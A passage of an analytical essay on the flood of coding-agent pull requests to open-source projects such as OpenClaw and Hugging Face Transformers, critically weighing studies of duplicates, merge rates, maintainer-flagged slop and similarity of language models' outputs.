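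Bathija thinks this happens because contributors now rely on the same few coding agents, such as Claude, Codex, Cursor and Devin. If they also give those agents similar prompts, their pull requests will resemble each other, and a large group may contribute few more ideas than a small one. He argues that this weakens a well-known argument for open source, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

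### Linus's law

Bathija attributes the line to Linus Torvalds, but Eric Raymond wrote it, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999). Raymond was trying to explain why Torvalds's way of running the Linux project worked, and he named the principle Linus's law. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he gives a longer version: with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. Torvalds added that these are usually different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

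Raymond's reasoning supports Bathija on the importance of diversity. He thought that more users find more bugs because each uses the program differently, and that each co-developer brings slightly different tools and ways of thinking. If 500 contributors look for a bug independently and each has a 1% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. If all 500 rely on one agent that either can detect the bug or can't, the chance stays at 1%. OpenClaw's contributors must fall between these extremes, since they use several agents and run the software on different computers for different purposes.

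Bathija's examples don't show how diverse the contributors' thinking was. The SearXNG example is a new feature, and Linus's law is about bugs. The other two examples are bugs that several people found, which fits the law. A loss of diversity would show up in the bugs that everybody missed, which a list of duplicates can't include.

Torvalds's distinction between finding and fixing bugs matters here too. People often notice bugs by using a program, and a user doesn't need an agent to see that search results are in the wrong language. In such cases, agents could make the fixes more alike, but the finding would still be as varied as the users. In the automated set-ups that Josh Lehman described, however, the agent also finds the bugs, so Bathija's worry applies to both finding and fixing.

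Raymond's account depended on other conditions that held less well at OpenClaw in early 2026. He expected contributors to select themselves by using the software, learning how it worked and producing a reasonable fix. An agent lets people skip learning how the software works. He also wrote that people debugging a program need little contact with each other but do need to communicate with a coordinating developer. At 3,400 pull requests a week, that developer runs out of time even if every contributor thinks differently.

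Raymond thought duplicated work was only a minor problem for Linux, because frequent releases spread each fix before many people had started on the same bug. In the early days, Torvalds sometimes released more than one version in a day. A fix that sits unread in a queue can't spread this way, so a backlog leads to more duplicates.

### Duplicates before coding agents

Bathija's three groups contain at least 21 people, on a project that had received close to 30,000 pull requests by April. He doesn't say how he chose these examples or how many duplicates there were in total, so duplicates could have been rare or a large part of the queue.

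Duplicate pull requests were a familiar problem before coding agents. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2019), in *What the Fork*, examined 1,131 GitHub projects and found that, on average, maintainers had rejected 3.4% of closed pull requests as redundant. The figure was 51% in the worst-affected project. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Redundancy, Context, and Preference*, identified 3,619 duplicates among 333,200 pull requests to 26 popular projects, or about 1.1%. They counted only duplicates that a reviewer had pointed out in a comment, and removed pairs whose contributors evidently knew of each other's work, so the full number was probably higher. *Detecting Duplicate Effort in GitHub Contributions* reports that searching pull requests and issues together greatly increased the number of duplicates found.

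Most of the duplicates in the 26 projects arose because people didn't know what others had done. In about 95% of pairs, the second contributor seems to have started work after the first pull request was already public. Some people hadn't searched for earlier work, and others had searched but missed it. When Li and colleagues searched GitHub for one duplicate using three important words from its title, it appeared on the seventh page of results.

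They also found that duplicates were more likely to come from newcomers, to fix bugs, and to address problems already reported publicly. OpenClaw had many newcomers, so it would probably have received plenty of duplicates even if those newcomers had written all their code by hand.

The volume of pull requests would also have added more duplicates. In a hypothetical project where contributors choose at random from 1,000 equally attractive tasks, each of 34 pull requests in a week has about a 3% chance of sharing its task with another. With 3,400 pull requests, the chance rises to about 97%, even though contributors think no more alike. Real tasks differ in how attractive they are, which makes duplicates even more likely.

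Bathija's examples do look unusual beside the older data in two ways. The groups of duplicates are larger than those in the 26 projects, which averaged just over two pull requests, and the titles are identical. High volume might explain the larger groups, but the identical titles are harder to explain that way. In about half of the older pairs, the titles shared less than a quarter of their main words. For example, two contributors to AngularJS, a tool for building web pages, changed the same line of the same file under the titles "Fixed step12 correct file reference" and "Changed from phone-list.html to index.html".

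The four identical titles for SearXNG therefore suggest that agents wrote them, and they are Bathija's best evidence for his explanation. But they don't show that the four contributors had the same ideas about the feature, and Bathija doesn't compare their code. The title follows a common convention in which "feat" marks a new feature and the brackets name the part of the program, which leaves few natural ways to word the rest. Some of the four may also have copied an earlier pull request, perhaps to earn credit for it.

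The 94-minute gap between the two Brave fixes is also weak evidence that the second contributor started before the first fix was public. An agent can write a small fix in minutes, so the second contributor could have started well after that, as most people who sent duplicates did in the older projects.

People can pursue the same goal with quite different ideas. In *I Analysed 200 PRs in Shadcn-UI/UI To Find Duplicates*, Mhatre used AI models to look for pull requests with the same purpose in shadcn-ui, a collection of components for web pages. Three contributors had tried to fix the same broken link by changing three different files. One replaced the address, another changed how the site handled paths, and the third renamed the references. The scan flagged 69 redundancies in 200 pull requests, but this figure is rough, because Mhatre found that the system sometimes reported false connections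 between large pull requests and sometimes missed a match when two people had solved a problem in very different ways.

Estimates for agents' pull requests vary widely:

- Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, classed 142 of 600 rejected pull requests as duplicates, or about 24%.
- *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked at rejected bug fixes and found that another pull request had already solved the problem in 8.8% to 31.8% of cases, depending on the agent.
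- Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, put the share of rejected fixes that something else had replaced at only 5.9%, but they could find no clear reason for about half of the rejections they studied.

Not all of these were competing attempts by strangers. The example quoted by Ehsani and colleagues is a pull request that was replaced by a larger one, possibly from the same team, that combined several related changes.

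Duplication is not obviously a more common reason for rejection than it was before coding agents. A thesis, *Improving Collaboration Efficiency in Fork-based*, cites an earlier finding that maintainers rejected 23% of pull requests on GitHub because of redundant development. This presumably means 23% of rejected pull requests, since 23% of all pull requests would be far above Zhou and colleagues' 3.4% average. If so, it is close to the highest of the new overall estimates. The projects and definitions differ too much for a firm comparison.

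### How alike language models' answers are

Research on language models also supports Bathija's explanation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters.

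*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. The paper reports no sign of two tight clusters in 750 time metaphors collected from 15 models. It also objects to the original baseline, which compared answers to one prompt with answers to different prompts. Two metaphors about time will look more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, even if the metaphors express quite different ideas. The paper suggests using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas as the baseline instead.

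Comparing models with people avoids part of that problem, because both can answer the same question. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers were closer together than people's in every language tested. Most pairs of models also gave more similar answers than the average pair of people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarises a similar result by Wenger and Kenett, who used standard creativity tests and allowed for differences in how the answers were structured. Models' tendency to give similar answers is probably real, although its size depends a good deal on the baseline.

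The multilingual study also found that repeated answers from one model were more similar (0.857) than answers from different models (0.750). By analogy, a project should get more variety if its contributors use several agents than if they all use the same one. If so, Bathija's list of agents is mildly reassuring.

However, none of these studies measured code. There are many good metaphors about time, but a bug may have only one sensible fix, which careful programmers would all reach on their own. Contributors have more freedom when they choose what to work on or design a new feature, so the ten or more SearXNG pull requests would make a better test than the bug fixes. If pull requests from the same agent had similar designs and those from different agents did not, that would be good evidence that the agents determined the designs. If designs from the same agent varied as much as designs from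 different agents, the contributors or their prompts probably still mattered.

### What arrived at Transformers

Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes a project with OpenClaw that looked at duplicates on a larger scale. The project began in March 2026, when a maintainer of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, complained that pull requests were arriving faster than people could review them and wrote, "I think we need to do something drastic." Most of the pull requests came from coding agents.

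The team used a language model to sort 772 pull requests, submitted between June 2025 and April 2026, by their titles and descriptions. New features made up 42%, fixes 39% and documentation 13%, and the rest were various chores. The number of pull requests rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. Documentation's share fell from 24% to 5%, mostly because everything else grew. Documentation pull requests fell from about 11 a month to 8, while features rose from about 14 to 72. Hugging Face treats these as agents' pull requests but doesn't explain how it identified them.

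The fixes were concentrated in a few parts of the code, including model loading and the tokenizers, which break text into the pieces a model processes. The team found that a visible bug could receive ten or twenty attempted fixes within hours of being reported. It calls the duplicate rate high but gives no overall figure.

In the clearest example, a single issue asked for a mechanical refactor of how the library recorded models' outputs, and 39 people responded with nearly identical pull requests. Each one changed the file for a different model, so merging one would have left the other 38 still to do, though Hugging Face calls them duplicates. They looked alike because the issue asked everyone to make the same kind of change, and 39 programmers working without AI would probably have produced much the same thing. Still, reading them one by one was as repetitive for a maintainer as reading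 true duplicates, and a single combined pull request could have replaced them all.

### How the team grouped related pull requests

The team needed to find related pull requests automatically to save maintainers from that repetition. Comparing every pair in full soon becomes slow, because 3,400 pull requests make about 5.8 million pairs.

Hugging Face built a tool called Swarm Sweeper that connects related pull requests. It makes a "hard" connection when two pull requests refer to the same issue, and a "soft" one when their code or descriptions look similar. It gives unusual terms more weight when it compares code, because two changes that mention the same obscure function are more likely to be related than two that share a common word.

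GitCrawl, one of OpenClaw's triage tools, compares the meaning of texts, the code changed and the files touched. It bases part of this on Jaccard distance, which measures how little two sets overlap:

distance = 1 − (items in both sets / items in either set)

If one pull request changes files A, B and C and another changes B, C and D, they share two of the four files, so the distance between them is 0.5. GitCrawl compares short numerical fingerprints of each change, which is much quicker than comparing the full text.

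Each method can miss duplicates. The 39 refactors touched different files, so a tool that looked only at files would not have connected them, but the issue number does. The three link repairs in shadcn-ui also touched different files, and both methods could miss them if the pull requests didn't mention an issue. The team found that the two tools identified real duplicates but disagreed on borderline cases. An agent with access to both did better than either alone, though it used an enormous number of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. The team published no error rates, so it's hard to say how far a maintainer could trust the groups without checking them.

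### Merging the pull requests into a test copy

The team then tried to merge every open pull request into a copy of Transformers to see what broke, an experiment they called Transformers Thunderdome. An agent tried to combine each group of related pull requests in a separate working copy and judged whether the result was valid. In one batch it merged six fixes in sequence and ran checks after each. In another it merged or repaired some pull requests, abandoned one because the code had changed since its author wrote it, and undid another after it failed the checks. It also rejected groups whose changes were already in the library.

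Hugging Face reports that hundreds of changes went into the copy, but not how many pull requests the agent tried or rejected. We can therefore use the copy to see what happened to changes that had already passed a filter, but not to work out how many of the original pull requests were harmless.

To look for damage, the team ran three small language models on three standard tests, using first the original library and then the merged copy. All nine scores stayed the same:

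| Test | SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | Qwen3, 600 million parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0% | 30% | 15% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and these models are tiny by current standards. They got most of the questions wrong with the original library, so their scores had little room to fall, and two were already zero. Those zeros are odd because both tests are multiple-choice, and someone guessing among four options would get all of twenty questions wrong only about 0.3% of the time. The smallest model may have given answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

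The scores are also coarse. All are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each test used only twenty questions. If so, the models gave 29 correct answers out of 180, and the other 151 could all have changed to different wrong answers without affecting the scores. Identical scores therefore don't establish Hugging Face's conclusion that the merged copy "produces identical outputs".

A larger problem is that these tests left out much of the library. A program runs only the code it needs for its task, and the three models come from only two families. If the 39 refactors went into the copy, most of the files they changed would never have run. Code that handles images, trains models or supports new models would not have run either. The tests could reveal a fault that stopped the library from loading these three models or seriously disrupted their answers, but a broken change elsewhere would go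 unnoticed.

Even a thorough version of this comparison would mainly show that the merged changes had done no harm, not that the fixes worked. All nine scores would have stayed the same even if every fix had been useless. Hugging Face acknowledges that the changes may have touched code that its tests did not use, and wants to run the project's full automated tests on both versions. That would catch more damage, but testing each fix would still require reproducing the original bug and checking whether it is gone.

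### Duplicates as donated tokens

The team was more hopeful about duplicates than Bathija was. Contributors had paid for agents to examine the code, and even a wrong fix might point to something that needed attention. The team suggested treating such pull requests as "token donations". If 28 people separately report trouble with tokenizers, for example, maintainers have reason to look there.

Maintainers made good use of some duplicates before agents arrived. Li and colleagues describe one who preferred one of two competing pull requests but asked its author to add a test from the other. Another reopened a rejected pull request when the preferred one stalled. Hugging Face found that combining several agents' attempts usually gave a better result than any single attempt, because the merging agent could choose the cleanest code. Hugging Face doesn't say how it judged the results, but if the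 finding is right, the attempts must have differed in useful ways, which counts against the idea that all the contributors thought alike.

How much maintainers learn from duplicate pull requests depends on what they already knew. They learn much more from five people who run into an unreported deadlock than from twenty fixes that follow a public bug report, since those mostly repeat the report. Bathija's third example may have involved an unreported problem, but he doesn't say whether anyone had reported it first. The code may be of little use to a maintainer like Steinberger, who would rather have his own agent write the fix.

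The donations also take up maintainers' time. In the 26 older projects, each group of duplicates occupied more than two reviewers on average, who wrote more than five comments before anyone noticed the overlap. Nearly a fifth of duplicates went unnoticed for over a week. Automatic sorting shifts some of this work to computers, but the Transformers team found that checking every incoming pull request could use up its AI subscriptions in hours.

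The value of the donations depends on the question Bathija raised, because twenty similar reports are strong evidence only if the people behind them reached their conclusions separately. If an agent wrongly reports a certain kind of fault one time in ten, five independent reports would all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. If all five came from the same agent making the same mistake, they could all be wrong nearly one time in ten. To the extent that Bathija is right about shared thinking, a maintainer should give less weight to the number of duplicates and more to whether someone can reproduce the bug.

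## Studies of many repositories

OpenClaw and Transformers are both AI projects, so their users are unusually likely to have a coding agent. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in 294 popular projects of many kinds. The title refers to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it can't serve its real visitors.

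Research on many repositories found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the repositories received 6.8% more pull requests than expected. The merge rate was 1.06% lower than expected overall and 18.18% lower for people who contributed only once.

All three figures are relative changes. For example, a 1.06% fall from an overall merge rate of 80% would lower it only to about 79.2%. The one-time contributors' rate was nine percentage points below the forecast, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to roughly 41%.

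### How Afroz and colleagues made the estimate

The researchers started from an online directory of projects that welcome newcomers. They kept projects that had at least 5,000 stars, were steadily active and had started in 2023 or earlier, then collected the 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues opened from January 2023 to December 2025. They removed accounts whose names contained one of three common bot markers, but kept agents working through their owners' accounts.

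Next they combined the projects into weekly figures, giving busier projects more weight. They used a Bayesian structural time series, a statistical model that forecasts how a series would have continued based on its past behavior, with a range of uncertainty. They fitted the model to data from 2023 and 2024, forecast 2025, and treated the gap between the forecast and the real figures as the likely effect of the AI surge.

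The published results imply a forecast of about 7,645 pull requests a week, compared with about 8,165 that arrived. The difference of 520 a week adds up to about 27,000 over the year. Multiplying the changes in volume and merge rate gives the approximate change in the number of merges:

| Contributors | Pull requests | Merge rate | Implied number of merges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | +6.80% | −1.06% | +5.7% |
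| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% | +3.2% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% | −13.4% |

Like OpenClaw, the projects probably merged more pull requests in total but a smaller share of those opened. But they merged fewer from one-time contributors, who had opened exactly one pull request or issue on a project.

One-time contributors supplied about one in 18 pull requests, and recurring contributors supplied about 96% of the increase. The recurring group includes paid staff, long-standing volunteers, and anyone whose agent opened at least two pull requests. Newcomers probably accounted for a several times larger share of OpenClaw's surge than of the increase in these projects.

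Issues ran 8.12% below the forecast, although Afroz and colleagues had also expected more of them, because agents can write bug reports too. To test their method, they pretended that the surge had begun in January 2024, a date that should have shown no effect. The test showed no significant effect on the overall pull request figures but did show one on issues, so they treat the issue results with more caution.

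### Problems with the forecast

The 6.8% could be ordinary growth. The study's totals imply that projects received about 7,650 pull requests a week in 2023 and 2024, almost exactly what the model forecast for 2025, so the 6.8% is in effect a comparison with the average of those two years. If pull requests had grown by 4.5% a year throughout, 2025 would have been 6.8% above that average without any AI surge. The test with the false date is evidence against strong earlier growth, but it used only one year of training data and could have missed a modest rise.

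No comparison group exists, because anyone can use a coding agent on any public repository. If some similar projects had been out of agents' reach, the researchers could have subtracted the change in those projects from the change in the rest. Without that comparison, the effect of AI remains mixed with the effects of other changes in 2025, such as growth in GitHub's membership.

A few busy projects may also account for much of the increase. Afroz and colleagues give the example of Kibana, a data exploration tool, which went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. If Kibana would otherwise have stayed at its 2024 level, it accounted for 181 of the 520 extra pull requests, more than a third.

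The merge rates in the table are also inconsistent. The one-time group's share of pull requests hardly changed, so if recurring contributors' merge rate fell by 3.45% and one-time contributors' by 18.18%, the overall rate should have fallen by about 4%, but the reported fall is 1.06%. The model forecast each series separately, so the results need not agree, but the mismatch suggests that the estimates are less precise than their two decimal places imply.

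The fall in one-time contributors' merge rate is still the study's strongest result. It was nearly three times the rate's usual variation before 2025, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but AI may not be the only cause. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* found that popular projects sharply reduced the share of issues they labelled as suitable for beginners in the last of the four years it covered. With fewer of these issues to choose from, newcomers may have sent more changes nobody had asked for. Afroz and colleagues also ran the false-date test only on the overall figures, so a decline among one-time contributors could have started before 2025.

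Treating all of 2025 as the surge probably understates the surge's effect. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, found that most adoption happened between March and October 2025, so January and February fit better with the period before the surge. A yearly average also hides how much worse things may have become by December.

### What changed in 2026

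The data from Afroz and colleagues end in December 2025, before OpenClaw's surge. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that users made 1 billion commits, or saved sets of edits, in 2025 and were making 275 million a week by early April 2026. That is about 14 times the weekly average for 2025.

Merges grew much less than commits. *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that the number of merged pull requests had nearly doubled in a year. Many commits never go through a pull request, especially when people work alone on their own projects, so a fourteenfold rise in commits doesn't mean maintainers had fourteen times as much to review.

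*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) examined vLLM and SGLang, two busy projects for running language models efficiently. In the latest period, the monthly merge rate fell from 68.5% to 54.1% at vLLM and from 70.3% to 62.0% at SGLang. This rate is the number of pull requests merged in a month divided by the number opened that month, so a growing queue lowers it. Between the study's first and last periods, the average number of people who had changes merged each month rose from 12 to 274 at vLLM and from 14 to 186 at SGLang.

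Newcomers did much worse at some other AI projects. dparkmit compared the merge rate for people's first pull requests in 2026 with the rate over each project's whole history, leaving out pull requests that were still open:

| Project | Whole history | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| LangChain | 55.8% | 7.1% |
| crewAI | 35.7% | 5.6% |
| Transformers | 59.8% | 35.8% |
| diffusers | 69% | 67% |
| textgen | 56% | 60% |

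At most of the eighteen projects dparkmit studied, outsiders were opening pull requests at two or three times the 2025 pace, while the number of people able to merge them had stayed roughly flat. This imbalance does not predict which projects' merge rates changed most, though it looks like an obvious explanation for the overall decline. vLLM and SGLang received the most pull requests, yet their first-time merge rates fell the least. At a project called continue, the number of outside pull requests halved and the first-time merge rate still fell by more than 30 percentage points.

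Some of the declines followed the projects' own decisions. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, had reorganised its code and directed outside contributors to separate partner packages, which still merge 77% to 90% of pull requests. Transformers and diffusers both belong to Hugging Face, but only Transformers' merge rate fell sharply. A project's merge rate therefore depends heavily on what its maintainers want from outside contributors, even when every project faces the same new tools.

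### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) counted the pull requests that maintainers had openly marked as slop. This measures slop more directly than the merge rate does, since a low merge rate doesn't show how much of the unmerged work was slop.

Researchers searched the pull requests of 10,000 popular, well-established repositories, from each repository's first pull request to the end of July 2026. Maintainers sometimes rename or label unwanted pull requests, so the researchers looked for words such as "slop" and "ai spam" in titles and labels. One researcher checked all 1,959 results and removed 173 false matches, including cases where "slop" meant something else. The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one.

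The earliest dated from July 2024, and for about a year there were at most five a month. The count reached 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026, then peaked at 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. OpenClaw is probably too new to have been among the 10,000 repositories. In February, it received 342 pull requests of all kinds about every 17 hours.

All 1,786 came from 76 repositories, fewer than 1% of those searched, and half of the 76 had four or fewer. Raskin and colleagues concluded that slop was a serious problem for some maintainers but had not spread evenly across open source.

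The researchers' count is a lower bound on the pull requests that maintainers considered slop. The search misses any that a maintainer closed without renaming or labelling, even if the maintainer wrote "AI garbage" in a comment. Seven of the 1,786 pull requests had disappeared by the time the researchers read them in detail, and others may have disappeared before the search.

The growth may partly reflect a change in vocabulary, since "AI slop" became a popular phrase during the same period. The count is also not a lower bound on AI-written pull requests, because maintainers can mistake a beginner's work for an agent's. In 117 cases, one of the maintainer's stated reasons was that the pull request looked AI-generated. Authors protested in 4.1% of cases, and some denied using AI.

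Two repositories supplied about 42% of the total. Transformers had 454, and Click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291. Both are popular, but their maintainers' habits probably matter as much, because the count excludes pull requests that maintainers closed without a label. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of the flagged pull requests, and 339 of those were in these two repositories, which suggests that their teams routinely label slop without explaining why. Click also bans AI-generated contributions, so its maintainers can reject one without finding fault with the code.

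Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues contrast this with a merge rate of 84.73% in a study of 291 projects from before AI coding tools. A maintainer who labels a pull request "slop" has usually decided not to merge it, so the gap is less informative than it looks. The 0.6% is also not comparable with OpenClaw's merge rate of 9.3%, which covers both good and bad pull requests.

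A typical slop pull request contained one commit and changed two files, the same as a typical pull request in the earlier study, so maintainers couldn't have spotted slop by its size. They still dealt with most slop pull requests quickly. Half of those they closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours.

When maintainers did give reasons, the most common was a breach of the project's AI policy (141 cases), followed by changes that made no sense to them (122). They called 92 pull requests pointless and 76 duplicates. Duplicates made up about 4% of the total, well below the highest estimates for agents' rejected pull requests. The true share may be higher, because maintainers who have already dismissed a pull request as slop have little reason to check whether it is a duplicate.

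### How much code declares its use of AI

Many coding agents list themselves as co-authors on commits, so researchers can count the commits and pull requests that declare AI help. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers about a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. Pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% to 10% of the total between October 2025 and May 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a similar rise in commits in the projects it tracked, from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

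RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* reports a much lower figure. Fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits to fifteen critical projects in the first half of 2026 carried an AI marker, and two projects accounted for nearly three-quarters of the marked commits. RedMonk deliberately favoured projects written in C, an older programming language, and its sample is much smaller than AI World's. The choice of projects probably explains much of the difference.

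RedMonk also counted only code that the projects had accepted, so a project that received thousands of AI-written pull requests and rejected them all would score zero. The low figure is therefore compatible with maintainers' complaints, and RedMonk suggested that maintainers were keeping the slop out.

These figures are all minimums, because contributors can remove the marker or use a tool that never adds one. Among the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues read, only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. People who send careful work may be more open about using AI, so these percentages are not a safe basis for scaling up the other counts. Part of the rise may also come from tools that began adding the marker automatically.

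AI World offers some evidence against a general fall in quality. As the agents' share grew, rejected contributions fell relative to accepted ones. This ratio excludes contributions still awaiting a decision, so a growing backlog could hide a problem. But maintainers usually close obvious slop within hours, so they should have rejected a larger share if most of the new pull requests had been like that.

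Agents are also more common in new projects. *Agentic Much?* found traces of them in 22% to 29% of its projects by February 2026, and its companion paper, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found adoption more than twice as high in a sample of new projects. OpenClaw was only three months old in February.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

An increase in AI-written pull requests does not necessarily lower the merge rate much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI.

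The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

The researchers had the kind of comparison group that Afroz and colleagues lacked. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By their strictest estimate, AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

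Reviewers did not keep up. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before the push | By the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
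| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

This weakens the evidence from reverts, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and people were reading less of the code. A team may also repair a fault with an ordinary bug fix, which doesn't count as a revert. He and colleagues checked for this and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

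Reviewers elsewhere may also be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found traceable AI use in 17% of them by the end of the study period. By then, human reviewers were leaving about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, even on pull requests with no sign of AI. Automated checks may instead have left them with fewer mistakes to point out.

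The company and OpenClaw both had more code than people could review, but the company merged most of it and OpenClaw did not. Employees know what their team wants, usually agree on the work in advance, and will still be there when something breaks. Many of OpenClaw's contributors were strangers who had not agreed on the work with the maintainers. The company's experience suggests that this difference lowered OpenClaw's merge rate more than AI use did.

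### How extreme OpenClaw was

The merge rates below come from different definitions and periods, so only large differences between them mean much:

| Setting | Earlier merge rate | Later merge rate | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw, all contributors | about 48% | under 9.3% | over 80% |
| LangChain, first pull requests | 55.8% | 7.1% | 87% |
| Transformers, first pull requests | 59.8% | 35.8% | 40% |
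| vLLM, all contributors | 68.5% | 54.1% | 21% |
| 294 projects, one-time contributors | about 50% | about 41% | 18% |
| SGLang, all contributors | 70.3% | 62.0% | 12% |
| The company He and colleagues studied | 91% | 85% | 7% |

Merge rates fell in all of these settings, but OpenClaw's drop was several times larger than most of the others. LangChain's drop was as large, but it covers only newcomers and followed a decision to send their work elsewhere. OpenClaw's starting rate of 48% is also uncertain.

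OpenClaw stands out much more for volume. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied averaged about 28 pull requests a week each in 2025, and even Kibana averaged only 545. OpenClaw received 3,400 a week in February 2026, about two-fifths of the 294 projects' combined weekly average.

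## What maintainers say in interviews, surveys and written policies

OpenClaw's maintainers agree with Bathija that the project received a huge number of pull requests and that many were noise. GitHub filmed its interview with them about six months into the project, around the time he published his post. The "prompt requests" they describe are part of the surge he counted. They disagree with him about whom to trust, and they were more eager to keep receiving contributions from strangers than his post suggests.

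### OpenClaw's open door

According to GitHub, the team wanted OpenClaw to welcome first-time contributors, including those who depended on an agent. If a pull request had a promising idea but poor code, maintainers helped the contributor improve it or finished it themselves. Steinberger said he remembered how it felt when a project first accepted one of his own pull requests. Agents flooded the queue with pull requests, but they also brought in people the project was glad to have. Vincent Koc recalled merging work from non-developers, who could hardly have written that code before agents existed.

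Version 2.0 included work from 569 new contributors, which suggests that this welcome was real. But it did not help most people who tried, since first-timers had a merge rate of only 8.2% in Bathija's data, and Steinberger had asked people in January not to send him small fixes.

Bathija thought OpenClaw was coming to rely on contributors' track records as its filter. The maintainers told GitHub that contribution counts had become less informative, partly because some people copied others' pull requests to raise their own counts. The maintainers put more weight on agent transcripts and proof of testing.

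An agent could produce a convincing transcript for a change that nobody thought about, though. GitHub doesn't report how many contributors supplied transcripts or whether they had more pull requests merged. It also chose the quotations for an article that promotes its Copilot reviewer and security fund, so the interview is better evidence of what the maintainers value than of how well their methods work.

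### What 229 people said they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers to find out what other projects were doing. They found the maintainers through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. They drew a list of 11 measures from the interviews, then surveyed 229 people in open source about how likely they were to adopt each one in their projects. The percentages below combine "likely" and "very likely", and the effort ratings come from the interviews.

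| Measure | Effort | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---:|
| Stricter automated tests | Low | 73% |
| Closing pull requests with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their change | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring contributors to disclose AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
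| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age | Medium | 58% |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Trust based on verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Sharing triage among more people | High | 34% |

The high-effort measures were the only ones below 50%. People who are short of time seem to prefer measures that take little time, even though sharing triage would give them more reviewers.

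Of the remedies Bathija called for, respondents much preferred validation through ordinary tests to trust based on identity or endorsement. They were split on AI reviewers, with 39% unlikely to adopt them, including 23% who were very unlikely. Afroz and colleagues name Greptile as an example of such a reviewer. One interviewee thought language models were "very poor at detecting other LLMs". That is a fair objection to using them to identify AI-written code, but a reviewer can look for bugs without knowing who wrote the code.

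The order of the measures is more reliable than the percentages. The same people rated all 11, so the gap between 73% and 39% probably reflects a real preference among them. But the 73% figure may not hold for open source as a whole. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks and by emailing maintainers and contributors of the 294 projects they had studied, and people troubled by AI pull requests had more reason to reply. Some respondents were contributors, who may have no say over a project's rules.

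Respondents can also tick "very likely" without committing to anything. Their answers can't show whether a project will adopt a measure, keep it up for a year or find that it works.

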